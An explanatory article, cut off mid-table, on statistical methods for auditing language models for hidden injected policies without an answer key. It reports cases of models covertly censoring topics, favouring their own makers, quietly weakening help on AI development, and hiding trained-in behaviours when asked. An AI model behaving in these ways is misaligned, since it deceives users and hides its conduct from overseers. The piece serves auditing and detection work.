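# Latent class methods for finding which language models carry a hidden policy when no correct answer exists

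## Hidden policies and testing without a gold standard

Latent class models are statistical models that sort things into groups nobody can observe directly. Medical researchers use them to estimate how often diagnostic tests err when there is no error-free test to compare them with. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, present a similar problem. A company can train or configure its model to follow a rule that users never see, and an outsider who suspects the rule often has no answer key to score the model against. The medical method might help here too, though much depends on its assumptions.

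### Injected policies

An injected policy is an undisclosed rule or tendency that a provider or another party has deliberately put into a model. The provider can do this by choosing the training material or by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on selected examples. It can also leave the model unchanged and alter the settings it runs under. The simplest such setting is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. A model with the policy is called a carrier.

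The most familiar suspected case is evasion on politically sensitive topics. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, while none of the five American models refused more than 2.8%. The rules are public, but companies mostly haven't disclosed what they did to their models to comply, and any injected policy would be among those changes.

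A policy can also protect the provider. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and had it removed. So the person who injects a policy need not be acting for the company's leadership.

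A model's mistake can look the same as the result of a hidden policy. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That answer could come from a rule, or equally from the ordinary tendency of language models to make things up about people who barely appear in their training data. Pan and Xu therefore checked whether the problem depended on the topic. The gap between Chinese and other models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be surprising if the Chinese models were simply worse. Switching from Chinese to English also changed refusal rates less than switching from a Chinese maker to a foreign one, which is evidence against training data being the whole explanation.

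Training data could still be part of the explanation. Decades of censorship have removed whole subjects from the Chinese text that models learn from, so a model could inherit a gap on sensitive topics without anyone at the company intending it. Such a gap is not an injected policy, even if the replies look the same. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

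### Replies without an answer key

A straightforward way to audit a model is to ask it questions and count its errors against a gold standard, a reference test or answer key that people treat as free of error. A gold standard is often hard to write for topics where people suspect injected policies.

A reply can be evasive or slanted without being false. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one model left out the Great Firewall and replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". A fact-checker would struggle to find a false statement in that reply. Pan and Xu scored such replies as inaccurate because they omitted key facts, but another researcher might choose different key facts. Counting outright refusals also misses most of what matters. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) submitted 646 politically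 sensitive topics to DeepSeek and got an error or an empty reply on only 12, but they still found substantial evidence of suppression in the content of the other answers.

Answers to questions about the provider may be even harder to mark, because many of these questions ask for a judgement. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models grade how favourable each discussion was. One story concerned a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 replied that this was "a service quality issue, not a trust-breaking one". Many sensible people would agree, and the reply could not be marked wrong against an answer key. The slant shows up only in the averages. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed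 their own makers' controversies more favourably than one would predict from how they treated other companies and how other models treated those makers. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this slant in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

A neutral model whose answers could serve as the key is hard to find, because models differ on contested matters even when nobody suspects them of hiding anything. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and then to rate how positive each description was. The ratings varied with the region where the makers were based and with the language of the prompt, and they differed significantly even among the American models. Buyl and colleagues doubt that ideological neutrality is possible, and their analysis compares models with one another without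 assuming that a neutral position exists. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly hold that there is no universal standard of correctness for provider-specific policies.

### Whether a reply is right and whether a model carries a policy

A model either carries an injected policy or doesn't, even though there may be no agreed answer to whether its replies are right. The policy's presence depends only on whether somebody put the rule there. For example, the line in Grok's system prompt existed whether or not people agree on how much misinformation Elon Musk spreads.

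A model can carry a hidden policy even when no single reply reveals it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened its help on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had described the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document and expected it to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. The policy was therefore not fully undisclosed, but a user who had not read the document would have received a somewhat worse answer with nothing to distinguish it from the model's best effort. After a day of protest, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible.

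In an experiment, researchers can plant a hidden policy themselves, so they know which models carry it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned versions of a small open model on answers to China-related questions, with between a quarter and all of the answers taken from DeepSeek's evasive chatbot. For most commercial models, outsiders have neither a leaked prompt nor a candid safety document, and the available shortcuts are poor.

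Country of origin is one such shortcut. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described research in which Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Ten days later, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reported that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, when asked whether China violates human rights, began its reply with "Yes" and then listed the major documented areas. One frank reply does not prove that GLM-5.3 Flash is free of any policy, but it does make country of origin a poor way to identify the models that carry one. A model's name is also an unreliable guide. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that DeepSeek-R1 stood out on China-related questions when DeepSeek hosted it but not when Amazon did.

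Behaviour is better evidence, but on its own it cannot show that a policy was deliberate. Finke and Casper offer three explanations for the favouritism they measured. The company may have intended it, or may have caused it by accident, for example by training on text that its own employees wrote. Or the model may have developed the tendency without anyone directing it. Only an intended tendency is an injected policy, and the replies could be identical in all three cases. A method that uses only behaviour can therefore, at best, sort models by how they behave.

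### How medicine judges imperfect tests

Doctors have long faced the same problem of having to establish a fact about a patient that they can't observe directly. The standard way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to run it alongside a gold standard and count the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews what researchers do when they can't do this. The definitive test may be too expensive or too invasive, patients may decline it, or the profession may never have agreed on one. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

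Treating one imperfect test as the truth counts its errors as errors in the other tests. Walter and Irwig give the example of a senior clinician who is assumed to be always right, at least relative to junior students. Taking the majority verdict as truth is less arbitrary, but they point out that an observer who often disagrees with the majority may be no less accurate and may just be applying different criteria. This problem is more serious for language models, because if most of the models in a comparison carried the same policy, the model without it would be the one that disagreed with the majority.

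Latent class analysis treats every test as fallible and the truth as unknown. Walter and Irwig illustrate it with three radiologists who independently read chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three found no thickening in 1,513 of the men, all three found it in 34, and they disagreed on the remaining 145. Nobody knew which men really had the condition. Using only the counts of each combination of verdicts, the analysis estimated that the second reader missed 36% of true cases and the other two about a quarter each. Treating the majority verdict as the truth would have given lower miss rates, 25% for the second reader and about 15% for the others. The latent class estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

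### The terms of the method

Suppose an auditor has 100 language models, 10 of which carry a hidden policy, and one audit test, meaning any procedure that returns positive or negative for the suspected policy. Prevalence is the share of models that are carriers, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of carriers that test positive. If 8 of the 10 carriers do, the test's sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of non-carriers that test negative. If 81 of the 90 non-carriers do, its specificity is 90%. Both rates are fairly high, but a flagged model is still more likely to be a non-carrier, because the test flags 9 non-carriers and only 8 carriers. If 50 of the 100 models were carriers, the same test would flag 45 models, and 40 of them would be carriers.

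A latent class is a group whose membership nobody observes, such as "carrier" or "non-carrier". A latent class model assumes that each subject's class sets the probability of each of its test results. If an auditor runs three separate tests, each as good as the one above, each flags 17% of the models. If the results were unrelated, all three tests would flag the same model only about once in 200 (0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.005). But because the 10 carriers tend to set off all three, about five of the 100 models are expected to be flagged by every test. The hidden class explains this extra agreement, so the analyst can use the agreement to infer the class.

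That reasoning relies on conditional independence, the assumption that once a subject's class is fixed, one test's result doesn't help predict another's. Suppose two tests each catch 80% of carriers. If they err independently, both will catch the same carrier 64% of the time. If both work by looking for refusals, they will tend to catch and miss the same carriers, and the figure could be as high as 80%. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, note that medical tests often violate the assumption because they measure the same substance in the blood or all do better on severe cases. An analyst who ignores the dependence can overestimate the tests' accuracy, because tests that miss the same carriers still agree with each other.

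Finally, identifiability means that only one set of parameter values could have produced the distribution of the data. With a single test, the parameters are not identifiable. Suppose the auditor knows only that the test flagged 17 of the 100 models. That result fits 10 carriers and the error rates above, 17 carriers and a perfect test, or no carriers and a test that raises a false alarm on 17% of models. Testing more models would not help, because the test gives only one number, the share of positives, and there are three unknowns (the test's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence). For three tests in one population, Walter and Irwig count seven unknowns (two for each test, plus the prevalence) and seven independent numbers in the data. Three tests are therefore the minimum unless the analyst adds constraints or, as in the Hui–Walter design, a second population.

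The same arithmetic can apply to language models, with models in place of the miners and audit tests in place of the radiologists. Nobody has to decide what a correct reply about Hong Kong or a billing dispute would be. The tests only need to come up positive more often for carriers than for other models, and to make errors independently enough that their agreement is informative. If they do, the pattern of agreement might reveal which models are carriers.

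## Comparing a model with its peers

An auditor without an answer key can still check whether one model replies differently from the others. In June 2026 Arbabi and Kerschbaum published an audit method that does this without latent classes. The auditor picks a suspect model, measures how far its replies are from those of a group of other models, and tests whether that distance is larger than the ordinary distance between those models.

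They look for what they call "proprietary alignment", which is close to an injected policy but is defined by comparison. A model has it if its replies on some subject systematically deviate from those of other models. They say explicitly that the method detects this deviation and does not determine whether a model contains an intentional policy.

### Choosing the models and the questions

The target is the suspect model, which an auditor would usually choose because users or journalists had reported something odd. The other models, called baselines, should come from different companies, differ in design, and not be known to share the target's suspected policy, but they needn't be neutral or correct. In *Relative Bias*, a forerunner of the method, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) treated the baselines' consensus as a proxy for the truth, much as some medical studies treat the majority verdict.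 They now call the baselines a reference rather than a gold standard, although the distance formula hasn't changed.

The 2026 audit covered eight models. Four were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cohere Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large and Mistral Large. The other four formed two pairs. One pair was DeepSeek-R1 hosted by DeepSeek and DeepSeek-R1 hosted by AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The other was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Meta AI Chat, its Llama 4 chatbot. In each test, one model was the target and the other seven were the baselines.

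The auditor also has to choose a domain, the subject on which the policy is expected to affect replies. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, 100 on politically sensitive American issues and 50 on Meta. The American questions were a control, because if DeepSeek-R1 stood out on those too, its replies might just be unusual in general.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions, first listing topics and then producing several questions on each. It was given the name of the model under audit and instructed to write questions likely to expose behaviour unique to that model. This is reasonable for confirming a suspicion, but it makes the size of a deviation a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

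### Scoring the replies

The first score uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Arbabi and Kerschbaum mainly used INSTRUCTOR, which also takes an instruction about what to focus on. In the 2025 paper, for example, their instruction was to represent the text "for detecting political censorship or avoidance".

The distance between two replies is their cosine distance, which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For each question, the method averages the distances from one model's reply to the replies of all the others. It then averages over questions. With N questions and K models, the score of model j is

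D(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ dist(i, j, k) ]

where dist(i, j, k) is the distance between the replies of models j and k to question i, and the inner sum runs over every model k except j. The score has no meaning on its own and is only useful for comparing models on the same questions. It also has no direction, so a model that was unusually frank would score as high as one that was unusually evasive.

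The second score does have a direction, because a judge model rates each reply on a written scale. On the ten-point version, 1 is a neutral, factual reply, 4 is "soft evasiveness" and 10 is complete censorship or refusal. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and kept both out of the baselines because judges may favour their own replies. For each question, they subtracted the median rating of the seven baselines from the target's rating. The target's score was the median of these differences over all questions. They used medians because the steps on the scale may not be equal.

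Each score has its own significance test. For the distances, a one-sided Welch's t-test checks whether the target is further from the baselines, on average, than the baselines are from one another. For the judge's ratings, they use a bootstrap. They draw 20,000 new sets of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the target's score and the corresponding score for the baselines on each one. If the target's score is higher in nearly every draw, the deviation is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions.

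### Results

DeepSeek-R1 stood out clearly on the China questions, as did Meta AI Chat on the Meta questions.

| Questions | Target | Target's mean distance | Baselines' mean distance | p-value | Judge gap on the ten-point scale (GPT-5.2, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on China | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6, 7 |
| 100 on the US | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 0.08 | 0, 0 |
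| 50 on Meta | Meta AI Chat | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75, 2.5 |

The conclusions were the same with three other embedding models and with two-, four- and seven-point judge scales. The two judges often disagreed about individual replies, particularly on the four-point scale, but they agreed on which target deviated.

The control is good evidence against the objection that DeepSeek-R1 simply writes differently from other models. A difference in style should also appear on American topics, where the gap was small and not statistically significant. The control is weaker evidence against the possibility that DeepSeek-R1 learned its evasions from censored Chinese text without anyone intending it, because that would also affect only the China questions.

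The copy of DeepSeek-R1 on AWS had a mean distance of 0.0286 on the China questions, slightly below the 0.0318 for its baselines. If training data alone explained the evasions, this copy should have been evasive too. This suggests that something in DeepSeek's own service makes a large difference. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in the official app that interrupt or overwrite replies on sensitive topics, which fits this explanation.

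I would not conclude from this that the AWS copy is free of any policy.

 

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that even a privately run copy of R1 refuses or gives stock pro-government replies. The two studies used different questions, which may explain why the copy looked ordinary in one but not the other. The baseline of 0.0318 also includes the official DeepSeek chatbot, whose unusual replies raise the figure and would make a milder deviation in the copy harder to notice.

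Without a second copy to compare, an outsider could not tell whether a deviation comes from the model itself or from changes made to its output as it writes. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that a company could have produced any mix of replies an auditor observes either by retraining the model or by adjusting its word probabilities as it writes, provided the original model could have produced those replies. Both count as injected policies if they are deliberate and undisclosed. The difference matters when another company hosts the same model, because only a policy trained into the model will still be present.

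### The planted policy

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also tested the method on the four versions of Llama-3.1-8B they had fine-tuned on DeepSeek's evasive answers. DeepSeek's chatbot supplied 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the rest. They trained each version for 12 epochs, or passes through the data, and measured its deviation during training.

Both scores rose with the share of DeepSeek answers, and a deviation was detectable after as little as one epoch. This is good evidence that the method responds to the strength of a policy, at least when the policy resembles one it has already detected. However, the experiment had no version trained only on Claude's answers, so it doesn't show how much deviation fine-tuning alone causes. It also provides little evidence of how often the method would flag a model with no policy.

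### The false alarms

Arbabi and Kerschbaum ran a check in which each of the eight models took a turn as the target. On the China and Meta questions, the distance test flagged only the models originally suspected. On the American questions, where they expected no flags, it flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.0327 against 0.0268) and Meta AI Chat (0.0330 against 0.0267).

They regard both as false alarms due to style or choice of topic. They reply that the judge test removed them, since neither judge found a significant deviation in any model on the American questions. They therefore recommend the distance test for screening and the judge test for confirmation.

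Using the two tests this way is sensible, but it does not show that the alarms were false. Nobody knows whether Claude or Meta AI Chat has an undisclosed policy on American politics, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum cite a report of Meta's chatbot refusing politically sensitive questions. The judge test can also miss a real policy, because the median does not reflect behavior that occurs on fewer than half of the questions. If a model evaded 40 of the 100 questions and answered the other 60 as its peers did, its median deviation would be zero.

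### When several models carry the same policy

A more basic problem is that a model differing from its peers is not the same as it carrying a policy. Suppose k of the eight models carry the same policy. For simplicity, assume that every carrier is at distance 1 from every non-carrier and that models within each group reply identically. A carrier differs from 8 − k of its seven peers, so its mean distance is (8 − k)/7. A non-carrier differs from k of them, so its mean distance is k/7.

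| Carriers among the eight | Carrier's mean distance | Non-carrier's mean distance | Who stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | The carrier |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.29 | The carriers |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.43 | The carriers |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 | Nobody |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.71 | The non-carriers |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.86 | The non-carriers |
| 7 | 0.14 | 1.00 | The non-carrier |
| 8 | 0 | – | Nobody |

With four carriers among the eight models, all the models have the same score. With five or more, the non-carriers have higher scores than the carriers. The t-test also reverses when carriers become the majority, even though it compares the target's distances with those among the other seven models. With five carriers, a non-carrier's mean distance from its peers is 0.71, while the mean distance between those peers is 0.48.

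In that situation, the judge test would not flag the innocent models, because their ratings would be lower than their peers'. But it would miss the carriers, because once five of the eight models are evasive, the median baseline for any carrier is evasive too and the carrier's deviation is zero. The distance test would flag three models, the judge test would not confirm them, and an auditor following the recommended procedure would clear all eight. The judge's raw ratings would still show five evasive models, but relying on those would mean treating the judge's scale as an answer key.

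It is quite plausible that several models in a group carry the policy. All four Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study refused more often than the American ones. In a 2025 evaluation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528. An auditor who compared mainly Chinese models might find that the frankest one stood out.

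Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their baselines are Western and that other baselines could give different results. They suggest making each model the target in turn before an audit, and reclassifying or removing any baseline that both tests flag. They warn that a group can pass this check and still be biased as a whole. The auditor therefore needs good reason beforehand to think that most of the baselines are unbiased.

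### Significance and error rates

The p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ for DeepSeek-R1 is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if R1 were no further from the baselines than they are from one another. It isn't the probability that R1 has no policy. With enough questions, almost any consistent difference between models becomes statistically significant. Claude's gap on the American questions was less than a fifth the size of R1's gap on the China questions, but its p-value was still about 1 in 29 million.

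The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but GPT-4o wrote them in batches on shared topics, so the p-values are probably too small. This hardly matters for a gap as large as R1's, but it could matter for a borderline model.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also assume that the models are independent. This is hard to accept for their own group of models, which includes two hosted versions of DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. Even models from different companies share some errors. Two copies with the same policy would each have at least one close neighbour, which would lower both scores.

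They report neither a probability that a given model is a carrier nor a sensitivity and specificity for their tests. An auditor needs those figures to judge how far to trust a positive result. The check described above gives only a weak estimate of the false-alarm rate, because the same eight models supplied all the results and the AWS copy of R1 may not have been clean. The distance test ran 24 times and flagged the two original suspects and two other models. If every result other than the suspects' two flags should have been negative, the rate is 2 in 22, or 9%.

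A better estimate would need many models whose policies are known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that it does not disclose when asked. For any one behaviour, the models trained to have a different one could serve as non-carriers. Error rates measured on these models might not apply to commercial models, whose makers may have used other methods.

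### Measuring a tendency instead of a class

Another audit without an answer key uses terms closer to those of latent variable methods. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) first presented it in February as an application of latent trait estimation to nine models. A latent trait, such as how readily a model defers to authority, varies by degree, unlike a latent class.

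The models read short scenarios with blanks and filled them by choosing from options ordered along a scale, with unrelated blanks mixed in to disguise the purpose. Bosnjakovic found that the wording of the scenarios caused much of the variation, but that models from the same company also tended to behave alike.

A revised version extends the audit to 18 models from six companies and uses scores from 1 to 5. In it, Bosnjakovic states that the analysis compares average scores and rankings rather than fitting a latent trait model. On deference to authority, for example, Anthropic's models averaged 1.59 and Mistral's 1.94. Companies ranked in roughly the same order across 14 scales where one end represents a defined failing, but in no consistent order on the scales with no correct end, such as attitudes to existing institutions.

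Company averages can also mislead about individual models. Meta had the worst average for false balance, the tendency to present unequal evidence as evenly matched, but one of its models did better than every Anthropic model. A single small model had worsened Meta's average.

Scores like these are suitable for measuring a tendency that every model has to some degree, but they do not sort models into carriers and non-carriers, because an average of 1.59 or 1.94 does not show what score would indicate an injected policy.

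## How a latent class model estimates error rates without an answer key

A latent class model can estimate the tests' error rates and the probability that a given model carries the hidden policy, neither of which a comparison with peers provides.

### An invented example

Suppose an auditor runs three tests on 2,500 language models. All the numbers are invented. One model in five is a carrier, so the prevalence is 0.20. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, test B has 0.70 and 0.90, and test C has 0.60 and 0.90. The tests err independently within each class. No real audit would cover this many models, but using 2,500 makes the expected counts whole numbers.

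| Results of A, B, C | Models | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share that are carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 169 | 168 | 1 | 0.994 |
| + + − | 121 | 112 | 9 | 0.926 |
| + − + | 81 | 72 | 9 | 0.889 |
| + − − | 129 | 48 | 81 | 0.372 |
| − + + | 61 | 42 | 19 | 0.689 |
| − + − | 199 | 28 | 171 | 0.141 |
| − − + | 189 | 18 | 171 | 0.095 |
| − − − | 1,551 | 12 | 1,539 | 0.008 |

The auditor sees only the first two columns and has to estimate the prevalence and the error rates from those eight counts, then use those estimates to work out the last column.

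### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of getting the observed results under a particular guess at the unknowns. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

aᵢ = Πₖ sₖ^(yᵢₖ) · (1 − sₖ)^(1 − yᵢₖ)

bᵢ = Πₖ fₖ^(yᵢₖ) · (1 − fₖ)^(1 − yᵢₖ)

L = Πᵢ [ p·aᵢ + (1 − p)·bᵢ ]

The index i numbers the language models and k numbers the tests. The result yᵢₖ is 1 if test k is positive for model i and 0 if it is negative. Test k has sensitivity sₖ and false-positive rate fₖ, which is 1 minus its specificity. The prevalence is p. Πₖ means "multiply over all tests" and Πᵢ means "multiply over all models".

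The exponents select the probability that matches each test result. In the first line, the factor is sₖ when yᵢₖ is 1 and 1 − sₖ when yᵢₖ is 0. So aᵢ is the probability that a carrier would produce model i's results, and bᵢ is the probability that a non-carrier would. The auditor doesn't know which class the model belongs to, so the expression in square brackets adds the two probabilities, weighted by how common each class is. Multiplying the tests' probabilities within a class relies on conditional independence.

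Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the values of p, sₖ and fₖ that make L as large as possible.

### The probability that one model is a carrier

The same ingredients give the posterior probability, meaning the probability that a model is a carrier once its results are known. The probability that a randomly chosen model is a carrier and also produces these results is p·aᵢ. The probability that any model produces them is p·aᵢ + (1 − p)·bᵢ. Dividing one by the other gives

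qᵢ = p·aᵢ / [ p·aᵢ + (1 − p)·bᵢ ]

A carrier tests positive on A and B and negative on C with probability 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.224, and a non-carrier does so with probability 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0045. Weighting by the prevalence of each class gives 0.20 × 0.224 = 0.0448 for carriers and 0.80 × 0.0045 = 0.0036 for non-carriers. The posterior probability that a model with this pattern is a carrier is therefore 0.0448 / (0.0448 + 0.0036) = 0.93.

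For a model that is negative on A and B and positive on C, the two probabilities are 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.036 and 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0855. After weighting they are 0.0072 and 0.0684, so the posterior is 0.0072 / 0.0756 = 0.095. The two negative results outweigh the positive result on C, so the model is less likely to be a carrier than one picked at random.

A model flagged only by test A has a posterior probability of 0.37 of carrying the hidden policy, compared with 0.095 for a model flagged only by test C, because A raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer carriers. A vote would treat the two models the same.

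### The EM algorithm

The posterior formula needs the error rates, but the auditor can't count errors without knowing which models are carriers. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed this problem for patient records, where a patient's true answer may not be available. Their method, now named after them, uses expectation–maximization (EM) to alternate between estimating the error rates and estimating the true answers.

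1. Take a majority vote. Provisionally treat every model with at least two positive results as a carrier.
2. Use those provisional classes as an answer key. Count the prevalence and each test's error matrix, which for a two-way test contains its sensitivity, its specificity and their complements.
3. Put these estimates into the posterior formula and compute qᵢ for every model.
4. Count again, but let each model belong partly to both classes. A model with qᵢ = 0.88 counts as 0.88 of a carrier and 0.12 of a non-carrier.
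5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

In symbols, with n models, step 4 is

p = Σᵢ qᵢ / n

sₖ = Σᵢ qᵢ·yᵢₖ / Σᵢ qᵢ

fₖ = Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)·yᵢₖ / Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)

Pepe and Janes point out that these are the formulas anyone would use if the true classes were known, except that estimated class probabilities replace the true classes.

In the invented example, 432 of the 2,500 models have two or more positive results, and test A is positive for 371 of them. Scoring A against the vote therefore gives a sensitivity of 371/432 = 0.86, which is too high. The sensitivities of B and C are overestimated even more. This happens because each test's own result counts toward the vote it is scored against. The later rounds gradually correct these overestimates.

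| Stage | Prevalence | A: sensitivity / specificity | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.173 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.91 |
| After one round | 0.172 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.90 |
| After three rounds | 0.178 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.89 |
| True values | 0.200 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.90 |

The estimates here need many more rounds to get close to the true values. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can be quicker on other data. Walter and Irwig also started from the majority opinion when they analysed their chest X-rays, and their estimates settled after three rounds.

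The method also works for more than two labels. If raters sorted replies into frank, evasive and refused, each rater would have a three-by-three error matrix. The entry for "truly evasive, labelled frank" would be the sum, over the rater's "frank" labels, of the probability that the reply was evasive, divided by the same sum over all the rater's labels.

### Where the information comes from

With exactly three tests there is also a direct solution, which Pepe and Janes derived to make the method less of a black box. It starts from how much more often two tests agree on a positive than unrelated tests would. In the example, A flags 20% of models, B flags 22%, and both flag 11.6%. Unrelated tests would both flag 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4%, so the excess (the covariance) is 0.072. The same calculation gives 0.060 for A and C and 0.048 for B and C. Test A's sensitivity is then

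0.20 + √(0.072 × 0.060 / 0.048) × √(0.80 / 0.20) = 0.20 + 0.30 × 2 = 0.80

The first 0.20 is the share of models that A flags, which would also be A's sensitivity if its flags were unrelated to the hidden policy. A's estimated sensitivity rises as A agrees more strongly with the other two tests, relative to how strongly they agree with each other. When tests share errors, the latent class model therefore overestimates their accuracy.

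The 0.80 / 0.20 in the second square root is the ratio of non-carriers to carriers. The prevalence used in this ratio comes from comparing the three-way agreement with the pairwise agreements. Pepe and Janes say they have no intuitive explanation for this.

### What can go wrong with EM

Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but EM can stop below the maximum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* that the likelihood can have several peaks and flat regions, and that different starting values can lead to different ones. The simplest failure occurs when every test's sensitivity starts out equal to its false-positive rate. The test results then provide no information about class, so every model gets the same posterior, the next round returns the same estimates, and EM converges without separating the classes.

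Starting from a majority vote avoids that trap and is common. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), a quicker variant that assigns each item wholly to one class in every round, starts this way, but it is guaranteed to converge only to a local maximum near the starting point. Another option is to run EM from several random starts and keep the best fit. Hanada and Futami (2026) caution in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that no finite number of starts guarantees finding the best possible fit.

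Zhang and colleagues' more principled remedy is to divide the raters into three groups, estimate each group's average error matrix from agreement between groups, and start EM from the result. Under their assumptions, a single round of EM then comes close to the best accuracy any method could achieve.

Estimates of exactly 0 or 1 cause a different problem. If test A's estimated false-positive rate is 0, the posterior formula gives any model that A flags a probability of 1 of being a carrier, regardless of its results on B and C. The next round then counts no false positives for A, so EM keeps the estimate at 0 from then on. This can easily happen in a small audit. With 40 models and the error rates above, there is about a one in eight chance that A is never the only test to flag a model, in which case the majority vote starts A's false-positive rate at 0. The usual formulas for standard errors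 also fail at such values. Hanada and Futami's guarantees therefore require every parameter to be some distance from both 0 and 1.

Some versions of the algorithm leave out the prevalence, which amounts to assuming that half the items are positive. The pseudocode in *SkillAggregation* (2024), which applies Dawid–Skene to the verdicts of language-model judges, does this. The omission may be harmless when the classes are balanced, but it matters when the policy is rare. In the invented example, it would raise the posterior probability that a model flagged only by A carries the policy from 0.37 to 0.70, and an auditor would wrongly accuse 81 non-carriers in that row of the table.

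In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) construct a case in which most of the raters are spammers. Majority voting fails in this case no matter how many raters take part, while the Dawid–Skene estimate rapidly approaches the truth. But they also show that majority voting is more robust when the Dawid–Skene model's assumptions are wrong.

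### Two skin tests for tuberculosis

The invented example is useful because its true values are known. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) tried the approach on real data with only two tests, to evaluate the then-new Tine test against the standard Mantoux test. Both are skin tests applied to the arm, and a hardened area above a fixed size after 48 hours counts as positive.

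Two tests in one population would not be enough to estimate the error rates, so the study used two populations with very different rates of tuberculosis. One sample came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

| Mantoux, Tine | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| + + | 14 | 887 |
| + − | 4 | 31 |
| − + | 9 | 37 |
| − − | 528 | 367 |
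| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

Hui and Walter assumed that each test had the same error rates in both places and that the two tests erred independently. That left six unknowns to estimate from the six independent numbers in the table. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The estimated error rates, shown in the following table with standard errors in brackets, were low.

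| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
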